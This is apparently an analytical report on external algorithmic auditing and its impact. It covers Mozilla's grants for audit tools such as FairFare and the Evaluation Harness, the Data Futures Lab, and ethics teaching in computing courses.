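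They found that only some audits lead to the consequences the auditors wanted. They give no percentage, since the effects of most academic audits were unclear. They suspect that many academics treat an audit as an intellectual exercise. Among academic audits of particular products, models or algorithms, 32.5% of abstracts mentioned some form of "bias" but only 14% mentioned "accountability". Abstracts are weak evidence of what the academics wanted, because they have little room for anything but findings.

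One of their successful cases is the challenge by Foxglove, a non-profit legal organisation, to the algorithm that set A-level grades in England in 2020, after the pandemic closed the exam halls. The government abandoned the algorithm's grades that August, but students were also protesting in the streets, so Foxglove can't take all the credit. The effect of legal action is clearer in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, an Idaho case in which the American Civil Liberties Union obtained a court order that stopped the state from using an algorithm to cut support for people with developmental disabilities.

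The consultancy ORCAA's audit of HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, had much less effect. HireVue stopped using facial analysis, but only after a privacy group had filed a complaint with the FTC. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting what ORCAA had found. Birhane and colleagues say the audit had less effect because HireVue had commissioned it and decided its scope, and because it was too general to support any specific demand.

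This fits their broader conclusion that an audit achieves more when the auditor names a target and specifies what it should do. Whom the auditor works for also matters. ORCAA's client was the company being audited, while Foxglove and the American Civil Liberties Union acted for people the algorithms had harmed.

Birhane and colleagues also concluded that journalists' audits had the most impact of any kind, but this doesn't follow from their data. They collected every academic study they could find at certain conferences, but for journalism they chose two of the most prominent outlets, ProPublica and The Markup. Famous investigations will look more effective than a broad sample of academic papers even if the average journalist's audit achieves nothing. The comparison is more useful for showing how audits succeed than for ranking auditors.

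### Tools or legal power?

Limited legal access and weak enforcement probably hold external auditors back more than a lack of tools does. Ojewale and colleagues asked mainly about tools and methods, but their interviewees kept returning to data they couldn't get. A better scraper is little help to an auditor who might be sued for using it. In the Idaho case, a court order was the decisive step, and HireVue made its main change after a complaint to a regulator.

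The journalist with the scrapers would dispute part of this. In that person's experience, inside access can be "a trap" because the company chooses what to show, whereas the system's outputs directly affect people. The journalist would therefore find an exemption from the anti-hacking law more helpful than official access to platforms. This is a disagreement about which law to change, and the journalist still considers legal change a higher priority than tools.

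Priorities are different for auditors who already have access to data. A government auditor can often obtain the data but then needs help understanding it, choosing a method and combining several open-source packages. Better tools would make that work easier. They could also help civil society groups that are good at advocacy but lack people who can do complex statistics.

The EU has since strengthened the law for one group of auditors. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines, and detailed rules for non-public data took effect in October 2025. That December, the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The Act doesn't help anyone who wants to audit an employer's hiring software or a welfare agency's algorithm. *Addressing the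 regulatory gap* (Hartmann 2024, revised 2025) argues that rules modelled on the EU's AI laws should provide for data access and third-party audits, with a role for civil society.

More access won't settle what counts as a good audit. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (2025) argues that internal audits easily become "safety-washing", that external audits need credible standards, and that industry can't credibly write those standards for itself. For *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (2025), Bogen's team sorted hundreds of assessment methods by scope and independence. She warns that vague terms let companies tick boxes while ignoring real risks, and describes a trade-off between access and credibility, which is roughly the choice between ORCAA's position and the journalist's. The OAT survey found nearly 200 standards tools, but these evidently hadn't produced standards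 that auditors agreed on.

Research on audit tools has since begun to address language, a gap in the survey. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a 2025 workshop paper that also draws on 35 practitioner interviews, finds that even evaluation tools, the most plentiful kind, often work in only one language and ignore the setting in which people use a system. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), Zhao, Ryan and colleagues designed audit tools with educators in Hawai'i, where public schools must integrate Hawaiian language and culture into their teaching. Teachers there need to know whether an AI system misrepresents that culture, which a general fairness toolkit is unlikely to detect.

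## Which tools, data projects and courses did the grants pay for?

The Mozilla Technology Fund (MTF) paid for audit tools, giving about $1.1 million to 23 teams between 2022 and 2024. Mozilla began this funding while Raji's team was still counting audit tools. The Foundation also funded data projects through the Data Futures Lab and university courses through the Responsible Computing Challenge (RCC).

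### The Technology Fund's terms and first cohort

When Mozilla (2021) launched the fund, it offered up to $50,000 per project to applicants anywhere in the world, with or without institutional backing. The projects had to be open source. Each year's teams worked as a cohort for 12 months, with mentoring from Mozilla's fellows and staff.

An older Mozilla programme for open-source software held grantees to strict, contract-like milestones. Mehan Jayasuriya, who ran the new fund, gave teams more freedom and told applicants they could spend the money on maintenance. Auditors later asked Raji's team for this kind of funding. Fair EVA, a South African project that tests voice-recognition systems for bias, used its award to improve its code and write documentation, according to Jayasuriya (2024) in *2022 Impact Summary*.

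Fair EVA was one of five projects on bias and transparency that Mozilla chose for 2022. Algowritten looked for sexism in written texts, and MAKHNO was meant to monitor which posts social media platforms remove. TheirTube showed what YouTube recommends to viewers with different interests, and its team used the award to build a similar tool for TikTok. The TikTok Observatory, by a group then called Tracking Exposed, collected data on what TikTok promotes and hides.

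In March 2022, less than a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Observatory's team reported that TikTok was blocking 95% of its content for users in Russia. Jayasuriya (2024), in *Impact Story*, wrote that TikTok changed its behaviour because of the team's investigations, but the evidence given is the team's own statement, and TikTok was under pressure from many sides during the war. The team also said that one of its reports prompted a group of US senators to write to TikTok's chief executive, which is easier to check than why TikTok changed its behaviour.

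Mozilla Foundation says 80% of the 2022 projects, or four of the five, became more sustainable. *Overall MTF Impact Statistics* (Jayasuriya, 2024) gives the same percentage for projects that gained contributors, gained users, built new infrastructure and did maintenance. Only two reported that more outside software now depended on theirs, which is probably the hardest of these results to achieve. The summary doesn't define "sustainable", and all the figures come from the grantees, who had reason to please a funder they could apply to again.

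### Eight auditing tools

Mozilla (2022) opened the call for its second cohort in September 2022. It had chosen the theme, auditing tools, with Raji and Abeba Birhane. It announced the eight winners in March 2023, six months before Raji and Birhane's team finished its survey of tools. The completed survey therefore can't have guided the choice of projects, though what Raji and Birhane already knew probably did.

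Each winner received $50,000. Mozilla (2023) didn't sort them by audit stage, so the stages below are inferred from each project's goals.

| Project | What it examines | Main audit stage | Later activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics (France) | Recommendations on TikTok and YouTube | Data collection | Investigated TikTok Lite with Mozilla, July 2024 |
| CrossOver (Check First, Finland) | What social media and Google show people in different countries | Data collection | Investigations in eight French-speaking countries and regions by July 2023 |
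| Gigbox (Workers' Algorithm Observatory, US) | Algorithms that run gig work | Data collection | Its tool FairFare still in use, December 2025 |
| Countering Tenant Screening (Wonyoung So, US) | Services that landlords use to vet renters | Data collection | Unclear |
| Zeno (Carnegie Mellon University, US) | How AI models behave | Performance analysis | Linked to the Evaluation Harness in 2024 |
| Evaluation Harness (BigScience, US) | Large language models | Performance analysis | New version released in May 2026 |
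| AI Risk Checklists (Responsible AI Collaborative, US) | Risks that an AI system may pose | Harms discovery | Unclear |
| Reward Reports (GEESE, US) | Whether a system behaves as its designers assumed | Standards identification | Unclear |

Half of the projects collect data without the operator's help, which addresses one of auditors' main complaints. None is mainly about communicating results or organising a response to them, two of the stages with the fewest tools in the survey.

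AI Forensics, formerly Tracking Exposed, was the only team to win grants in both years. It had already released most of its tools, but other people found the code hard to use because it was poorly tested and documented. The second grant was meant to fix that. In 2024 the group and Mozilla reported that TikTok Lite, a version of the app for slow connections, lacked important safety features.

CrossOver relies on devices that volunteers keep at home. The devices imitate users of sites such as YouTube and Google News and record what the sites recommend. Check First then compares these recommendations with the data the platforms supply to programmers, where such data exist. A mismatch would suggest that researchers who rely on official data are not seeing what users see. The grant was to extend a pilot in Belgium by adding 14 devices in seven French-speaking countries.

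To study tenant screening, So planned to collect screening services' reports on renters, along with the experiences of people whom landlords had turned down. Enough reports could show which facts about a renter lower a score, but the sample would have to include accepted renters for comparison.

Auditing firms treat their lists of possible risks as confidential, so the Responsible AI Collaborative wanted to build open checklists from its AI Incident Database. Reward Reports is for AI systems that keep adjusting to feedback. Designers write down what they expect a system to do, then compare this with what it does over time. This is more useful to internal auditors than to external ones, who rarely know what the designers assumed.

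### FairFare: measuring Uber's share of the fare

Gigbox led to FairFare, a web application that collects pay records from Uber drivers. FairFare is the only tool that the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, a group based at Princeton and Penn State, lists on its website. The group also credits the Technology Fund there for its funding.

In June 2023 the researchers approached a union, Colorado Independent Drivers United. A bill to make ride-hailing companies more transparent had just failed in the state. Some organisers blamed the failure on a lack of data, because the companies' lobbyists could cite internal figures while the union had anecdotes and screenshots. Union members suspected Uber was keeping too much of each fare, so the project set out to measure the "take rate", the percentage the platform keeps.

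FairFare needed data on what passengers paid as well as what drivers received. The researchers first proposed putting a code in each car that passengers could scan to enter their fare. Drivers objected that a passenger might complain and Uber might then close their account. The team instead used Argyle, a company that retrieves people's work records with their permission and whose Uber data included passengers' fares. To check the data, one researcher ordered rides from another who drove for Uber, and the figures matched what both had seen in the app. FairFare covered only Uber because Argyle's records for Lyft, Uber's main rival, didn't include fares.

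Calacci, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FairFare*, define the take rate as

take rate = platform fees ÷ (passenger's price − tips) × 100.

If a passenger pays $22, including a $2 tip, and the platform keeps $6, the platform's take rate is $6 ÷ $20, or 30%. The average take rate was also 30% across 76,625 rides by 45 Colorado drivers. The drivers had guessed 55% and thought 21% would be fair.

The 30% figure counts cheap and expensive rides equally. Dividing the average fee ($7.44) by the average price without tips ($21.89) gives about 34%, which is closer to Uber's share of all the money passengers paid. The result also depends on when the rides took place. They go back to 2017, and the take rate peaked at around 44% in 2021–22 before falling to about 24% in 2024.

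The analysis probably overstates Uber's share, because Calacci and colleagues left out rides on which Uber lost money, such as heavily discounted ones, and didn't count the bonuses Uber paid to drivers. Their claim that Uber takes more from airport rides holds for the most common take rate but not for the average, which was 29% for airport rides, slightly below the overall average. The 45 drivers, whom a union recruited, may not be typical of Uber drivers in Colorado, let alone elsewhere.

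Colorado's governor signed a transparency bill in June 2024. Since February 2025 the law has required companies to show drivers and passengers, after each trip, what the passenger paid and what the driver received. Organisers told the researchers that FairFare's data had helped them negotiate, particularly examples of rides on which Uber took 80% or more. The averages were less useful because they contradicted what members believed.

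The evidence for this influence is a single 45-minute interview with two union officers, who hoped to go on working with the researchers. One researcher was also a part-time organiser for the union. Calacci and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say they can't trace any phrase in the law to their data. FairFare probably made the union better prepared, but it is unknown whether the bill would have passed without FairFare.

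FairFare has since spread well beyond Colorado. By December 2025, it held data on four million rides from more than 1,000 accounts, according to *New tool drives gig workers toward wage transparency* (Schwarz, 2025). In Seattle, drivers whom a platform has wrongly removed can claim compensation if they document their earnings for the previous 12 weeks. FairFare can print that record. Princeton researchers also worked with Washington State's largest ride-hailing union on a tool for calculating lost wages. *FareShare* (2026) reports that 178 workers signed up during a three-month trial and that the tool could cut the time for each calculation by over 95%.

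### The Evaluation Harness: testing language models

The Evaluation Harness tests a language model directly, so it needs no volunteers. A user chooses a model and a set of tests, and the software runs every question through the model in a fixed format and scores the answers.

Two laboratories could publish different scores for the same model on the same test if they format the questions differently. For example, a test might include a question about which gas plants absorb, with four possible answers. The software can show the model all four, labelled A to D, and check which letter the model rates as most likely to come next. Or it can leave out the options and check which full answer the model rates as most likely. A model that can identify the right answer but handles lettered options badly could fail the first version and pass the second.

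*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) draws on the Harness developers' three years of experience with such problems. It reports that models are sensitive to how a test is set up, and that researchers often can't reproduce or properly compare published scores. In an audit, a company could therefore choose the set-up that gives its model the best score. If the company and its auditor run the same open-source code, they can at least check each other's figures.

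The team planned to use Mozilla's grant to add collections of summaries in several languages that people had rated for quality. These would allow models to be tested in languages other than English and on tasks other than multiple-choice questions.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, still publishes the Harness. It released version 0.4.12, with dozens of contributors, in May 2026 (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026, *lm-evaluation-harness*). A larger revision is under way, according to EleutherAI's *A framework for evaluating language models*. Little of the Harness's success is due to Mozilla, since the developers had been working on it for about two years before the grant.

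Most of the Harness's users may not be auditors either. The notes for a 2024 version in EleutherAI's *Releases* mention researchers who used it to design new kinds of model, create benchmarks and run experiments on evaluation itself. The same version let users send their results to Zeno, which has a visual interface as well as one for programmers. The visual interface could help an auditor look through a model's mistakes without writing code.

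### From auditing to the environment

In 2024 the Technology Fund gave $50,000 to each of ten projects on AI and environmental justice. Jayasuriya (2024) explained the change in *What's Ahead* as a move into another new field. Most of the projects Mozilla lists for that year use AI to study environmental problems, such as illegal or harmful mining, methane leaks or air pollution, rather than studying AI itself. The exceptions include CodeCarbon and Zeus, which measure the emissions or energy use of computing and so could support an audit of AI's environmental impact.

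In August 2024, Jayasuriya promised further reports on the 2023 and 2024 cohorts. Less than three months later, the Foundation closed the division that ran the fund.

### The Data Futures Lab and the drivers who own their platform

FairFare helps drivers find out what Uber does with their fares. The Drivers Cooperative, a ride-hailing service in New York, put drivers in charge of the platform. It was one of the first projects in the Data Futures Lab, which funded experiments in data stewardship (who controls data about people).

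Drivers own the cooperative and receive its profits. It piloted a payment algorithm that guaranteed them $30 an hour before expenses. An elected board settles disputes with customers so that an algorithm alone can't decide them, and some drivers have trained as data analysts. Erik Forman, a co-founder, found that drivers cared more about steady work and income than about owning their data. But ride-hailing companies use data to set pay, so control over the data also gave drivers some control over their income.

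The cooperative and three other organisations each received $100,000 from the Lab in 2022, according to DT Next's *Mozilla adds 4 privacy-centric organisation to Data Futures Lab*. Driver's Seat, also a cooperative, gives drivers data about their earnings. Place Trust makes city maps and puts them in a legal trust for public use, and Digital Democracy's app helps people record human-rights and environmental abuses. For 2023, the Lab offered four more awards of up to $100,000 for platforms where communities pool their data for a shared purpose, according to APTN's *[Call for Proposals] 2023 Data Futures Lab Cohort* (2022).

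The Lab also had an Infrastructure Fund for tools that other developers could reuse. Its five awards in March 2024, of up to $50,000 each, came from a field of more than 250 applications. Mozilla's *The Data Futures Lab welcomes its 2024 Infrastructure Fund awardees* (2024) describes three projects that could be useful to auditors:

- The Data Provenance Initiative traces the origins and licences of more than 2,000 datasets used to train language models.
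- A group at Imperial College London was building a toolkit to detect when artificial data, generated to resemble real records, still reveals private information.
- Fundación Vía Libre was extending EDIA, the bias-testing tool that later joined the Incubator, with a dataset of Argentine stereotypes.

The other two awards went to a South African team designing a data licence and to FLAIR, which helps Indigenous communities build speech recognition for their languages from about 500 recorded phrases.

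By November 2024 the Lab was no longer a separate programme. It had made $1.5 million in grants and funded 20 projects, according to *Building a Human-Centric Data Economy*, Siegel Family Endowment's case study of the Lab. Siegel concludes that projects like these need patient funders who accept failure, as well as investors who want more than a financial return. Forman, for example, said that signing up drivers had been easy compared with running a technology company on far too little money. Grantees also valued the contacts they made.

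Siegel also draws a lesson more favorable to the Lab, that funders should judge such work by its long-term effect on the whole field, not by how individual projects turn out. This is partly reasonable, since a failed experiment can still teach others something, but it also makes failure very hard to detect. Siegel had an interest in the Lab's success because it had funded the Lab, and its case study offers mostly counts of projects, events and users. The best figure is for the Drivers Cooperative, which grew from over 5,000 drivers in 2022 to over 9,000, though neither number measures how many drove regularly or how much the Lab contributed.

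### Ethics in computing courses

The Responsible Computing Challenge is the oldest of the three programmes and the only one still running. Kathy Pham co-ran its first phase. Mozilla, Omidyar Network, Schmidt Futures, Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the Mellon Foundation, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund and the US Agency for International Development have helped pay for it.

The challenge awarded $3.5 million in the United States between 2018 and 2021, according to Mozilla's *Responsible Computing Challenge*. In 2022 it expanded to Kenya and India, offering universities there up to $1.2 million, and it later added South Africa. In October 2023 Mozilla (2023) announced $2.225 million for 15 American institutions. By then Mozilla wanted computing departments to work with the humanities and social sciences. At Howard University, for example, the money was to teach students to find and correct bias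 in how AI programmers read data.

The 2026 round, with the Mellon Foundation, offers up to $125,000 over two years for undergraduate teaching. Mozilla's *Responsible Computing Challenge funding opportunity* rules out an ethics course that isn't connected to the rest of the curriculum. Mozilla expected to choose ten universities, but its wiki lists nine.

Northeastern University in Boston, a winner in the first round, set aside two classes in its existing introduction to AI course for ethics. A philosopher taught both, and each lasted an hour and forty minutes. In the first, students discussed whom a self-driving car should endanger if it can't avoid a crash, and whether a survey of public opinion should decide this. They then worked out who else the cars would affect and how those people's interests might conflict.

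The second class was closer to auditing. Small groups examined real systems, including the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. They looked for possible sources of bias, such as training data shaped by past injustice, and tried to predict whom it would harm. For homework, each student analysed another AI application.

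Kopec, Magnani and colleagues (2022), in *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, measured the effects of these classes and similar ones in four other courses. Students rated their agreement with four statements on a scale from 1 to 5, before and after the classes. Agreement that technology design involves values at many points rose from 3.87 to 4.21. Agreement that any lawful design choice is morally acceptable fell from 1.80 to 1.61, as the teachers had hoped. The other two ratings changed by less than 0.1, partly because most students already held the desired view strongly.

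The researchers also included a statement that the classes shouldn't have affected, about how sure students had been before university that they wanted to study computing. Agreement with it rose by 0.08, as much as for one of the four real statements. Only the two larger changes were still statistically significant after the researchers accounted for this.

Even those may not be due to the classes. The study had no comparison group of students who took the courses without the ethics sessions, and only 189 of 431 students gave usable answers both times. The two teachers co-wrote the study, and the challenge's grant paid for it. Students said afterwards that the classes had motivated them to deal with ethical problems in their careers (4.03 out of 5), but nobody checked whether they did so once they were working.

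Harvard, another first-round winner, had surveyed students about its ethics sessions before the challenge began. *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) reports that more than 80% in every course found the sessions interesting, but this measures enjoyment rather than learning. Mozilla's main figure for the whole programme is a count of 64,211 students in four countries.
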